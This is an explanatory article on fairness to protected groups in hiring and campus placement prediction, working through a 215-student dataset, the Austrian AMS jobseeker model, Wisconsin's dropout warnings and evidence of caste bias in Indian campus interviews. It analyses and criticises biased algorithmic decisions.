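# Fairness across protected groups in AI-assisted hiring and campus placement prediction

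## How placement models and hiring tools work

A placement model predicts from a student's record whether the student will get a job through the college, or at what salary. A screening tool scores, ranks or filters job applicants for an employer. Most of these programs learn from records of past students or hires, so they can carry old differences between men and women, or between castes, into new decisions, even when sex and caste are not among their inputs. Protected attributes are characteristics on which law and ethics forbid discrimination, such as gender, race, caste, age and disability. People who share one are a protected group. Checking a model for fairness to such groups first requires knowing its inputs, its outputs and how people use the results.

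### Campus placement and graduate recruitment

In India many students find their first job through their college. A placement office invites companies, collects applications, schedules interviews and sets rules for both sides. The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), a group of highly selective public engineering colleges, publish their rules. IIT Madras' *Recruiters' Guide & Policies Document* for 2023-24 describes the process. Students registered and submitted résumés by mid-August, and research scholars checked the résumés' claims. Companies paid 10,000 rupees to register, described each job and chose which departments could apply for it. They shortlisted candidates from the résumés, ran tests from mid-September, held group discussions if they wanted to, and interviewed from 1 December. Companies could not make offers on the spot; they had to see every shortlisted candidate and then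 send their selections to the office.

A student who receives an offer leaves the placement process. IIT Madras removes students from its portal after the interview slot in which they receive their first offer and counts them as "placed". IIT Kanpur's *Placement Policy for Students 2024-25* is stricter. A student who gets only one offer in a slot must accept it, and students may not apply privately to companies that recruit on campus. Other colleges have looser rules. At NIT Sikkim, students who accept an early offer are excluded only until the institute's placement rate reaches 40%.

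Much of the selection happens before any interview. The college group CGC requires 55% in the 10th- and 12th-standard school examinations and 60% in the degree for placement support, which helps explain why placement data on adults of 22 or 25 include their school marks. Companies can also see protected attributes at this stage. IIT Madras sends them each applicant's photograph, name, nationality and disability status along with the grades. IIT Kanpur makes students responsible for checking that they are eligible, and where a company rejects people with a particular medical disability, the institute tells students to "please ensure that you do not have that disability".

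Business Today's *IIT placements* (2026) reports that about 17,000 students across 23 IITs are in this winter's final placements. At IIT Kanpur, 732 students had offers by the end of the first day, according to Business Standard's *Fewer software roles, new recruiters reshape IIT campus placements* (2026). Of the 817 offers, 313 were pre-placement offers, which companies typically make to their former interns. The newspaper's sources say several established recruiters have left the ordinary placement drive to hire this way, so more of the hiring decision is now made months earlier, based on how students perform as interns.

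British students mostly apply directly to employers, to as many as they like, and universities advise them without controlling access, so employers receive many applications. *5 trends you need to know from ISE's Recruitment Survey 2025* (Tyler, 2025), written for the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a membership body, reports 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3, 86 in 2022/3 and 140 in each of the last two years. *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) gives 141 for 2026. These figures come from large employers. *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes the 2025 survey as a poll of 155 large companies that received more than 1.8 million applications in total. Few recruiters can read that many closely, which is the main reason they buy screening tools.

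### The tools employers use

A résumé scorer extracts text or fields such as degree, skills and years in a post from each résumé, compares them with the job description or the résumés of the employer's past hires, and returns a number. In a game-based test, the candidate plays short computer tasks, and the software converts the moves into scores for traits such as attention or willingness to take risks. Pymetrics is a well-known vendor of these tests. Video interview software records answers to fixed questions and scores what the candidate said. Some products also score how the candidate said it.

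Ranking software sorts the applicants for a post, and the recruiter decides how far down the list to read. The software does not formally reject anyone, but if the recruiter stops at the twentieth name, its ranking has in effect rejected everyone below.

Large language models, the newest of these tools, take the résumé and job advertisement as plain text and rate, compare or summarize as instructed. An employer can use one without any hiring records of its own, so it is hard to tell what past outcomes, if any, the ratings reflect. Employers also use these models to draft advertisements and interview questions, as Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024) note in their research survey, *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*.

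Published figures for the use of AI in recruitment range from 4% to 88%, mostly because they measure different things. Mujtaba and Mahapatra cite an estimate that 88% of organizations worldwide used some form of AI in recruitment in 2019, but that figure includes chatbots and tools that recommend training courses. A 2025 survey by Ulster University found that 4% of employers had adopted AI in recruitment.

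ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) has the most usable figures for graduate hiring because it covers each type of test separately and distinguishes automation (preset rules, such as a pass mark) from AI (systems that learn from data to rank or filter). Automation was common, with 57% of numerical reasoning tests and 53% of situational judgement tests fully automated. AI rarely worked alone. Its highest share was 15%, in game-based tests, while in-person interviews and group tasks remained 94–100% human. Combined use of people and systems was most common in strengths-based aptitude tests, at 42%. Looking five years ahead, 62% of employers expected to use AI. The survey covers large British employers in 2025, so it probably understates current use, and comparable figures for India are hard to find.

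### A public dataset of 215 students

Employers and vendors rarely publish hiring records, so students and researchers who want realistic data to practise on often use "Campus Recruitment", a small dataset on the data-sharing website Kaggle. Ben Roshan uploaded it while he was an MBA student at Jain University in Bangalore. It has one row for each of 215 business students and 15 columns: a serial number, gender, marks and examination board for two school examinations, the school stream (science, commerce or arts), degree mark and subject, work experience, employability test score, MBA specialization and mark, placement status, and salary.

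Very little is known about where the file came from. Roshan (2022), in *Campus-Recruitment*, a description that another user copied to the data site OpenML, explains that teachers supplied it for programming classes in Python and R, thanks a professor, Dhimant Ganatara, for it, and calls the college "XYZ campus". The description omits the year, how the students were chosen, and whether they agreed to publication. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, found that protection against re-identification varies widely and that some datasets include people's full names. Roshan's file has no names, but the MBA mark alone takes 205 different values in 215 rows, so anyone who knew a classmate's mark could probably find the rest of that classmate's record.

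OpenML's *Detailed-Analysis-on-campus-recruitment* (2022) is the same table under a different licence, without Roshan's name. Hugging Face hosts an altered version that adds columns for skills such as Java and sales but has no gender column, so it can't be used to compare men and women.

The file is popular because it is free, it fits on a few screens, its outcome is a plain yes or no, and the only missing values are the salaries of the 67 students without a placement. Fairness researchers took it up because it also records gender. *RAWLSNET* (2021) used it to test a method for equalizing opportunity between men and women, and *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a doctoral thesis on automated machine-learning tools, still uses it. The file works well as a teaching example, but it is close to worthless as evidence about Indian employers, since nobody can say which employers, which college or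 which year it describes.

### From a record to a yes or no

The full table is in a university code repository, in a copy by the user s434732 (2021), and all the counts below come from it. Student 14 is a woman who scored 77% in her secondary school exam and 87% in her higher secondary exam, both under a central board, in the commerce stream. She scored 59% in her commerce and management degree and 68 in the employability test, and had no work experience. She finished her MBA in marketing and finance with 68.63%. She is listed as "Placed", with a salary of 218,000 (presumably rupees a year).

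A placement model uses everything in that record except the last two entries. The status is the label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. The salary is also left out because only placed students have one, and a model trained on it would learn that a blank means "not placed".

The simplest possible model uses a single input. Sort the 215 students by their secondary school mark and look up how often students in each band got a job:

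| Secondary school mark | Students | Placed | Share placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 60% to just under 70% | 78 | 56 | 72% |
| 70% or more | 87 | 82 | 94% |

Student 14 falls in the top band, so her predicted probability of placement is 0.94. A threshold then turns the probability into a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone with 60% or more gets a "yes".

Real placement models use more columns. A common type is logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with a weight on each and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

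$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Here each $x$ is an input, such as the school mark or a 1 for work experience, and training finds the weights $b$ that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Such a model would probably give student 14 a lower chance of placement than the lookup table does, because she had no work experience. In this file, 64 of the 74 students with work experience were placed (86%), against 84 of the 141 without it (60%).

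Any yes-or-no prediction can be right or wrong in two ways, and the four possible results make up a confusion matrix. For the lookup table with a threshold of 0.5 it looks like this:

| | Placed in fact | Not placed in fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted "placed"** | True positives: 138 (47 women, 91 men) | False positives: 27 (13 women, 14 men) |
| **Predicted "not placed"** | False negatives: 10 (1 woman, 9 men) | True negatives: 40 (15 women, 25 men) |

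Student 14 is one of the 138 true positives. The table classifies 178 of 215 students correctly, or 83%, compared with 69% for predicting "placed" for everyone. The 83% is slightly inflated because the table was tested on the same students used to calculate its probabilities; a proper check needs students the model has not seen. *Revolutionizing University Placements* reports 84% accuracy for an earlier logistic regression model. That model may have used different data, but an accuracy in the eighties does not by itself show that a model is sophisticated.

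In placement prediction, false negatives are students who would have got a job but were predicted not to, and false positives are students who were predicted to get a job but received no offer. Which error does more harm depends on how the college uses the prediction.

### Men and women in the same data

In the file, 100 of the 139 men (71.9%) and 48 of the 76 women (63.2%) were placed. These percentages are base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome in the data, regardless of what any model predicts. The gap is nearly nine percentage points, but the groups are so small that seven more offers to women would have closed it.

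A selection rate is the share of a group that a model or an employer picks. The lookup table's selection rates, at the threshold of 0.5, are 78.9% for women and 75.5% for men. So the model favours women slightly, in data where women did worse. The reason is that it uses only school marks, and the women's were better: 37 of the 76 women had 70% or more, against 50 of the 139 men. (All 50 of those men were placed. Five of the 37 women were not.)

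Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a rule that does not mention the group. Under the four-fifths rule in US guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. In Mujtaba and Mahapatra's illustration, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants, so the Black applicants' rate is half the white applicants' and the rule flags it. Among the 215 students, the women's placement rate is 88% of the men's, which passes. The model's result depends on the threshold. When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, only students with 70% or more get a "yes", and the model selects 48.7% of women and 36.0% of men. The men's rate is then 74% of the women's, so the rule flags adverse impact against men.

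Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Student 19, a woman, and student 28, a man, both had 63% in secondary school, came through the commerce stream, had no work experience, scored 68 in the employability test and specialized in marketing and human resources. Her MBA mark was more than six points higher and their other marks were close, but he was placed and she was not. This doesn't establish discrimination, because student 64, a man with a very similar record, was not placed either, and the file doesn't record where the students applied or how their interviews went. Disparate treatment is easier to test for in a model. If gender is one of the inputs, anyone can change F to M in student 19's record, leave the rest alone and see whether the predicted probability of placement changes.

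Deleting the gender column ends that test and the direct use of gender, but other columns may be proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected attribute without naming it. MBA specialization is a mild proxy. About 51% of the women (39 of 76) chose marketing and human resources, compared with 40% of the men (56 of 139). Students on that track had a placement rate of 55.8%, compared with 79.2% in marketing and finance. A model that learns to give students on the human resources track lower predictions will therefore do so for a larger share of the women than of the men, even without a gender column.

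## Deciding whether the forecast will help students or select them

Suppose a placement office knows in August which students will probably finish the year without a job. It can offer them coaching and mock interviews. It can also leave them off the lists it sends to employers, so that companies meet only the students they are likely to hire. The office can use the same model, data and scores either way, so its choice determines whether a low-scoring student gets help or loses an interview.

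Research on college dropout usually aims to help students. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, trained models on the records of 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a large American public university. The models forecast who would not return the following autumn, so that staff could reach those students early. A placement office could instead use a model's score to draw up its interview lists, and a lender could use it to refuse student loans, but these are possibilities, not verified cases. Colleges can also select students without a model, as CGC already does by requiring minimum marks for placement support.

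### Who bears the cost of an error

With a cut-off of 60% in the secondary school exam, the lookup table is wrong about 37 of the 215 business students. Which of those 37 are harmed depends on whether the forecast is used to help students or to select them.

| Use of the forecast | Who loses out | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching for students with a "not placed" forecast | Students who found no job and got no coaching, because the forecast was "placed" | 13 of the 28 without a job (46%) | 14 of the 39 without a job (36%) |
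| Interviews for students with a "placed" forecast | Students whom an employer would have hired, but whose forecast was "not placed" | 1 of the 48 with a job (2%) | 9 of the 100 with a job (9%) |

So with the same table and threshold, women fare worse if the college uses the forecast for coaching, and men fare worse if it uses the forecast for interviews. The numbers are small (three fewer women in the first row would close that gap), but the reversal can happen with any model. Equal opportunity and equalized odds, two fairness measures that compare error rates between groups, therefore mean little until the auditor knows what a "yes" leads to.

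The opposite errors are usually cheaper. Coaching a student who would have found a job anyway wastes a few hours, and so does interviewing a student whom nobody hires. A college can put the two costs into a simple rule. Let $p$ be the forecast probability of placement, $L$ the harm of leaving a student who needs coaching without it, and $C$ the cost of coaching a student who doesn't need it. Coaching is worth offering when

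$$(1-p)\,L > p\,C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{L}{L+C}.$$

If failing to coach a student who needs it does four times as much harm as coaching one who doesn't, the college should coach everyone whose predicted probability of finding a job is below 0.8. In this dataset, those are the 128 students who scored below 70% in the school exam. Five students who need coaching then miss it, instead of 27, but all five are women. The college also coaches 66 students who would have found jobs without it.

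The same threshold would be unsuitable for an interview list, because it would shut out those 66 students, 16 women and 50 men. If losing a job is nine times as bad as wasting an interview, the college should put forward everyone with a probability above 0.1, and nobody in the file falls below that.

A weakness of the rule for coaching is that it depends on coaching helping students with very low scores as much as those in the middle. Austria's employment service planned a national system around the opposite assumption.

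### The Austrian jobseeker model

In October 2018 the Austrian public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice or AMS, announced a model that would sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, the developers' description of the method, gave an example equation. It is a logistic regression, and it estimates the probability that a newly unemployed person will have at least 90 days of unsubsidized work in the next seven months. Some of its terms are:

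$$z = 0.10 - 0.14\,(\text{woman}) - 0.15\,(\text{care duties}) - 0.70\,(\text{aged 50 or over}) - 0.67\,(\text{health impairment}) + \dots$$

The equation describes a young Austrian man with no more than compulsory schooling, a steady work record and a favourable local labour market when every term is zero. His probability is 52%. A woman with the same record has a probability of 49%, or 45% if she also has care duties. The model counted care duties only for women, so a father who looks after his children stays at 52%. The probability for a man of 50 or over is 35%.

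The equation was a simplified picture of the system. As Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, the real one grouped past clients by their combination of characteristics and looked up what share of each group had found work. In other words, it was a much larger version of the lookup table for the business students. Two cut-offs then produced three tiers:

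| Tier | Rule | Planned service |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than 66% chance of 90 days' work in 7 months | Little support, since these people should find work anyway |
| Medium | Everyone else | The most counselling, and full access to training and job subsidies |
| Low | Less than 25% chance of 180 days' work in 24 months | Cheaper counselling from an outside provider, and few of the costly programmes |

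Employment services elsewhere have mostly used such forecasts to find the people at greatest risk and help them first. The AMS plan moved money away from those people. Although it was called a support system, it worked as selection at the bottom of the ranking, because jobseekers with very low scores lost help.

The model's negative coefficients for women and for mothers caused a public controversy. The service replied that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market, and its head defended the rule on care duties by saying they had little measurable effect on men's prospects. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, argued that groups with a history of discrimination would be placed in the low tier more often and so get less support. They also objected to the secrecy about the data and to the crude categories, which treat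 all women alike even though some sectors prefer to hire women.

The critics were right about the low tier, but the published equation is weaker evidence for their case than it seems, because it covers only the short-term chance, which decides who enters the high tier. A lower short-term score keeps a woman in the medium tier, where support is best. Eppel and colleagues rebuilt the tiers for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, using slightly different cut-offs, and found that the medium tier had the highest proportion of women. The low tier had many older people, people with health problems and people with few qualifications. These groups probably had more to lose from the plan than women as a whole.

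A better score could also hurt women. The version for young adults had a coefficient of +0.20 for women. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) applied it to survey and administrative data on 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna, holding back 30% of them for the test. The model misclassified about a third. It wrongly put 7% of those who did not find work in the high tier, and this rate was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. These women would have missed support because their forecasts were too optimistic. The test group was only about 200 people, so the gap depends on a handful of women, but it shows that the sign of a coefficient is a poor guide to who gets hurt. The service would also have saved little, because the model put only 15% of the people who found work in the high tier, and the rest would have stayed eligible for full support.

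Even a perfectly accurate model would not have justified the tiers. The "harsh reality" defence is about whether people will find work, but the plan depended on whether programmes help people with poor prospects less than they help others. Eppel and colleagues tested this by comparing participants in each programme with similar unemployed people who did not take part. The figures are the percentage points each programme added to the share of participants in unsubsidized work three years later.

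| Programme | Medium tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Training from outside providers | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | +5.7 | +6.5 |
| Temporary jobs in public and non-profit bodies | +4.4 | +5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, upper estimate | +18.3 | +23.9 |
| Wage subsidies, lower estimate | +1.0 | 0.0 |

Only outside training clearly did more for the medium tier. The result for wage subsidies depends on how many of the subsidized workers employers would have hired anyway, and the lower estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes they would have hired all of them. Participants were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the comparison group in ways the records don't show. Still, this is much better evidence than the service had when it drew up the plan, and it gives no general reason to move money out of the low tier.

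The system never went into national use. Austria's data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, a few months before the planned launch, for lack of a legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the public employment service (AMS) that December, the authority appealed, and the higher court sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the service again because advisers could overrule the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). In its own slides, AMS (2020) had already called the score a "second opinion" and left the decision to advisers, with exceptions such as young people and people with a job offer.

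Eurofound reads the ruling as support for continued use, but the service had to delete the data and the model in autumn 2020, losing about 2.5 million euros. Its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out a revival, VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. Kopf added that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. A newer model might predict better, but the question of who benefits from support would remain.

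### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012, Wisconsin's education department gave schools an estimate of each middle school pupil's probability of finishing high school on time, along with a label of low, moderate or high risk. It rightly advised schools to help the high-risk pupils first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked both the forecasts and their effect.

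The forecasts ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk. To measure the effect of the high-risk label, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below its cut-off. These pupils are almost alike, but only those on one side get the label, so a jump in graduation at that point is probably due to the label. They estimated a gain of about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12.

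That result is consistent with a useless system but also with a very good one, since 5 points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a school at the state's 35th percentile and one at the 85th. It also applies only to pupils near the cut-off, not to those at greatest risk. Still, after nearly a decade of accurate forecasts, the state could not show that they had helped anyone. One likely reason is that nobody had decided what should happen after a warning. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and the state kept no systematic record of what schools did.

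Randomized trials of similar systems are hardly more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which the US education department assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grades had not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also reduced course failures. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Both trials are older than the Wisconsin study.

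The order of the Wisconsin ranking also raised a fairness problem. The scores generally underestimated pupils' chances of graduating on time, especially for White pupils. In groups where 80% graduated on time, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk. Like the young women in Vienna, non-White pupils would wait longer for help because their forecasts were more favourable.

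The label itself can also harm students, even when the purpose is to help. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former pupil in Milwaukee, said, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." A college that coaches students because of a low score should count this among the harms of a false alarm, and could avoid some of it by not showing the score to teachers or employers.

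Perdomo and colleagues go further and argue that Wisconsin did not need individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, pupils' own records added little to the forecast. They argue that sending help to the schools with the worst results would have done as much good, provided the help works for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate.

For a placement office, doing the same by specialization works badly in the file of 215 students. Coaching everyone in marketing and human resources would reach 95 students, 42 of whom found no job, while coaching everyone who scored below 60% in the school exam would reach 50 students, 40 of whom found no job. The researchers warn against applying their finding to places unlike Wisconsin, so a college has to make this comparison using its own records.

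### Forecasts that make themselves true

A placement forecast can change who gets a job. When it does, the college can no longer judge the model by checking its forecasts against the results.

The lookup table forecasts "not placed" for all 50 students who scored below 60% in the school exam, but ten of them found jobs. If the college had kept all 50 out of interviews and those ten had found nothing elsewhere, every one of the 50 forecasts would have been correct. With no change for the other students, the table's accuracy would have risen from 83% to 87% only because ten people had gone without jobs. The group's placement rate in that year's records would be zero instead of 20%, so a model retrained on them would forecast no chance of placement for the next students with such marks. Allhutter and colleagues feared the same loop in Austria, where the service would withdraw support from people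 in the low tier, they would stay unemployed, and their records would confirm the forecast.

Good coaching has the opposite effect. If the college had coached the 50 and half of the 40 without jobs had found one, the table's accuracy would have fallen from 83% to 73%. Perdomo and colleagues say a high-risk warning should be "self-negating" in this way. A college that reports only accuracy would therefore rate the harmful use above the helpful one.

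Past help also distorts the data a model learns from. In the Austrian equation, people who had taken part in the service's programmes scored 0.21 to 0.57 lower than people who had not, depending on the type of programme. The service had offered the programmes largely to people who were struggling, so the lower scores are not evidence that the programmes did damage. When Eppel and colleagues compared participants with similar non-participants, they found that the programmes raised employment. Leaving coaching out of a college's data altogether causes the opposite error, because a student who got a job thanks to coaching looks the same as one who never needed it. Achterhold and colleagues make this point about the Austrian scores, which estimate people's chances with the support they had been getting, not without it.

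Finding out what would happen without support requires withholding it from some people, which Achterhold and colleagues consider unethical if the only purpose is to collect data. A college that selects students for interviews can check its model more easily by sending a few randomly chosen low scorers to interviews anyway and counting how many get offers.

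## Checking what the outcome label records

Whether a college wants to help students or select them, its model learns from a column showing who got a job. To be marked "placed", a student had to meet the minimum marks, register, apply, pass the tests and interviews, receive an offer and accept it. The label therefore depends on the college, the employers and the student, and only partly on the student's ability.

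Label bias occurs when the gap between the recorded outcome and what the user wants to know is larger for one group than for another. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would do well in a job. Employers make offers to 54 of those 60 men and 45 of those 60 women, and to nobody else. A model that predicts the offers perfectly makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. Yet it finds 90% of the capable men and only 75% of the capable women. An auditor can't detect this from the predictions and labels alone, so they also need evidence about how employers decided on the offers.

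### Rules and choices behind "not placed"

The most detailed evidence for India comes from the placement office of an elite public college. *Making the Elite*, by the economist Soumitra Shukla (2024), uses the office's records on 4,164 students over four years, covering every stage from application to final job choice. About half the students came from disadvantaged castes, meaning the official categories (Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes) for which Indian public colleges reserve places.

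Some students could not apply for some of the jobs, because companies there limit applications by subject, degree and grade average. A software post, for example, is typically open only to computer science students. In three of the four degree programmes, students from disadvantaged castes had grade averages 0.67 to 0.93 standard deviations below those of other students, so a minimum grade excludes more of them before any employer has read a résumé. As at IIT Madras, a first offer ends the student's search, and according to Shukla's 2022 version of *Making the Elite*, better-paying jobs are more likely to get the first day. The recorded salary is therefore the best a student could get on the day of their first offer.

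Other students were not really looking. About a quarter of the whole year group went on to further study, started businesses or took time out to prepare for civil service or MBA entrance exams. Another 5% found jobs after the regular season, at firms that mostly recruit in other ways. Before the season started, 159 students had dropped out, nearly all because they had accepted offers from their internships. A yes-or-no column for the regular season would record all these people as "not placed", including those who already had a job.

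It is unclear how many of them chose this freely. Shukla describes most students without an offer as having other plans or applying to only a few firms, but some probably went back to studying because no company wanted them. According to the earlier version of Shukla's paper, nearly all the students without a job called themselves "unemployed" in the college's survey two months after graduation, but that answer could also cover self-employment and gap years.

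About 90% of these students were men, so the records are of little use for studying women who leave the job search because of marriage or care duties. Such exits could matter in the file of 215 business students, which lists 28 women without a job. If nine of them had never looked for one, the placement rate among the women who did look would be 48 of 67, or 71.6%, almost the same as the men's 71.9%. If nine of the men had also not looked, the men's rate would rise to 76.9% and more than half the original gap would remain. The file does not record why students were without a job, so we cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

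A college can check the label better with its own records, because its placement office knows who registered, who was eligible, who got an interview and who turned down an offer. Splitting "not placed" into those categories and counting men and women in each takes an afternoon.

Removing the people who opted out still leaves some effects of opting out in the data, because employers also guess who will leave. The Society Pages (2017) describes research by sociologists Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik on applications to elite firms. Men whose applications showed signs of a privileged background got more callbacks than women with the same signs. Employers thought the privileged women would fit in well but doubted their commitment to a demanding full-time career. A woman who loses an offer for this reason has the same recorded outcome as a weak candidate.

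### A caste gap that opens at the interview

The roughly 1,030 jobs in Shukla's data all used the same four rounds. Employers read applications, set a written test (mostly online), watched groups of 30 to 35 students debate a general topic, and held non-technical personal interviews. The last column below gives the difference in pass rates between disadvantaged and advantaged castes, in percentage points, after allowing for grades, entrance exam scores, work experience, subject and degree.

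| Round | Average number of students per job | Share who passed | Difference for disadvantaged castes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application reading | 209 | 59.9% | −0.3 |
| Written test | 125 | 81.1% | 0.0 |
| Group debate | 102 | 25.8% | −0.1 |
| Personal interview | 26 | 26.1% | −29.4 |

If the two groups at interview were equally large, a gap of 29.4 points would mean success in about 41% of interviews for advantaged castes and 11% for disadvantaged castes. (Shukla's own phrase, "115% less likely", divides the gap by the average success rate for everyone, which is why it comes to more than 100%.)

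Pay followed a similar pattern. Graduates from disadvantaged castes earned about 23% less, and about 10% less after the same adjustments. Each job paid everyone with the same degree the same salary, so the whole difference came from who got which job. To find out where it arose, Shukla averaged the advertised salaries of the jobs each student was still being considered for after each round. About 90% of the adjusted gap appeared between the interviews and the offers. The 2022 version, which dates the records to 2012–2015, reports a gap of 17% before adjustment and 11% after, but it also places nearly all of the adjusted gap between the interviews and the offers.

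Shukla had no transcripts of the interviews and relied on other surveys for what employers ask. In Jodhka and Newman's (2007) survey, personnel managers at large companies in India agreed that questions about family background were important. One explained the assumption that "a good person comes from a good and educated family". Answers to such questions reveal caste much more reliably than surnames do at this college, where about 85% of students have names that don't clearly indicate it. Among students with names that indicate caste more clearly, the penalty appeared as soon as employers read the applications. This is the best evidence in the study that employers were reacting to caste itself or to something they associate with it.

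An employer could reply that the interviews pick up a real skill that the tests and debates miss. Shukla can't rule this out directly because the records show who passed each round but contain no scores. As one check, Shukla looked at jobs that had rejected most applicants before the interviews. If students from disadvantaged castes had been barely passing the earlier rounds, they should have failed more often where the competition was hardest, but they didn't.

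Caste would be a useful predictor for a model trained on these offers. In the 2022 version, Shukla estimates that employers valued an advantaged caste as much as a standard deviation of college grades, and a model without a caste column could still pick up part of this through correlated inputs. How much it picks up depends on the label. A student counts as "placed" after one success in many interviews, so that column omits many failed interviews, while a record of each interview's result would include them all.

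### Outcomes known only for people who got the job

An employer might avoid the bias in offers by training its model on later performance, such as ratings or promotions. But nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Shukla used data from a large careers platform to track promotions and length of service for 2,489 of the students who got jobs. Workers from disadvantaged castes stayed about 15% longer and were 9.6 percentage points more likely to be promoted, against an average promotion rate of 68%. So a model would learn to score these students lower if it were trained on offers from this college, but higher if it were trained on promotions.

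The promotion figures are consistent with interviewers setting a higher bar for disadvantaged castes, since people who clear a higher bar should do better afterwards, but they don't prove it. The right comparison is between the people in each group who only just cleared the bar, and Shukla could only compare averages. If one group has more outstanding people among its hires, its average will be higher even if the bar is the same. Shukla therefore repeated the comparison in more selective jobs, where hires should be more alike, and the advantage was about the same size. In the most selective tenth, it was 8.4 points with a standard error of 10.9, which is too imprecise to be informative. Promotion is also a manager's decision and may itself be biased.

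The promotion model would also be unsafe to use on all applicants. It has learned only from people who passed the interview, and the others may differ from them in ways the data doesn't record. An employer can find out only by hiring some people it would normally miss. Srivastava (2025) did something close to this in *Familiar Strangers*, an experiment at an Indian manufacturing firm that recruits through its workers' contacts. Lower-caste workers received a larger share of the invitations to recommend someone. Lower-caste workers' share of employment rose by 15 percentage points, and team output rose by 5%. No one could have predicted that gain from the firm's past hiring records, because they included too few of the people responsible for it.

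Many employers have no usable performance data, especially for new graduates. An easy substitute is to treat current staff as examples of success and everyone else as the comparison. Pymetrics builds its game-based tests from the results of employees whom the client considers successful. This is better than using all staff, but the examples are still limited to people the client hired. If the firm used to hire people who were like its managers, resemblance to its staff will include having similar schools, hobbies and manners.

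There is good evidence that elite firms have preferred candidates who resemble the people hiring them. According to Kellogg Insight's *A Tilted Playing Field*, Rivera interviewed 120 people who made hiring decisions at American banks, consultancies and law firms, and observed hiring from inside one firm's personnel department. Poets&Quants (2016) quotes her conclusion that "fit" had become a catchall for "hiring people who are similar to decision makers". Shukla reports that nearly 80% of the professionals Rivera surveyed approved of asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate. Shukla also reports that advantaged castes make up about 30% of India's population but hold nearly 95% of the board seats in its 1,000 largest companies. A model that identifies future leaders by their resemblance to current ones would have very few examples from outside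 those castes.

### A model that uses the bias to predict better

Guo, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Graduate Employment Prediction with Bias*, tried to build the job market's bias into their forecast for 2,133 students who graduated from a Chinese university in 2017. They wanted to identify early which students would struggle to find work, in order to help them. They had course grades, personal details and the employment agreements that students sign, and their label was whether the student had found a job.

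The researchers first looked for bias in each of 64 majors. They used chi-square tests to check whether employment differed by gender, ethnic minority status, hometown (city or county), and whether the student had passed the college entrance exam at the first attempt. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as bias. By this standard, they found bias by gender in three majors (English, applied psychology, and electronic information science and technology), by minority status in two computing majors, by hometown in physical education, and by entrance exam result in four majors.

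Ten of the 256 tests were positive. With a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about thirteen. The paper concludes that employment bias exists in some majors, but these results are consistent with there being none in any major. They don't show that the market was fair either, because the tests had too few students without jobs to detect any but very large differences. The average major had 33 students, and a model that predicted a job for everyone was right 86% of the time, so only around five students per major had no job. Even a real difference might come from students' choices, since the label doesn't separate those from employers' decisions.

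The prediction model, called MAYA, has several parts. It compresses each semester's grades into three numbers and reads the six semesters in order with a neural network designed for sequences. Because so few students lacked a job, a second network invents artificial records of such students until both outcomes are equally common in the training data. The bias enters through an extra term in the quantity that training tries to minimize:

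$$\Omega = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m<n} \lVert W(u_m-u_n)\rVert^2$$

Here $W$ is the network's weights, and $u_m$ is a list of four numbers calculated from major $m$'s p-values so that stronger evidence of bias counts for more. The term discourages weights that respond strongly to differences between majors' bias patterns. Guo and colleagues describe it as both capturing the biases and eliminating their influence, which are opposite aims.

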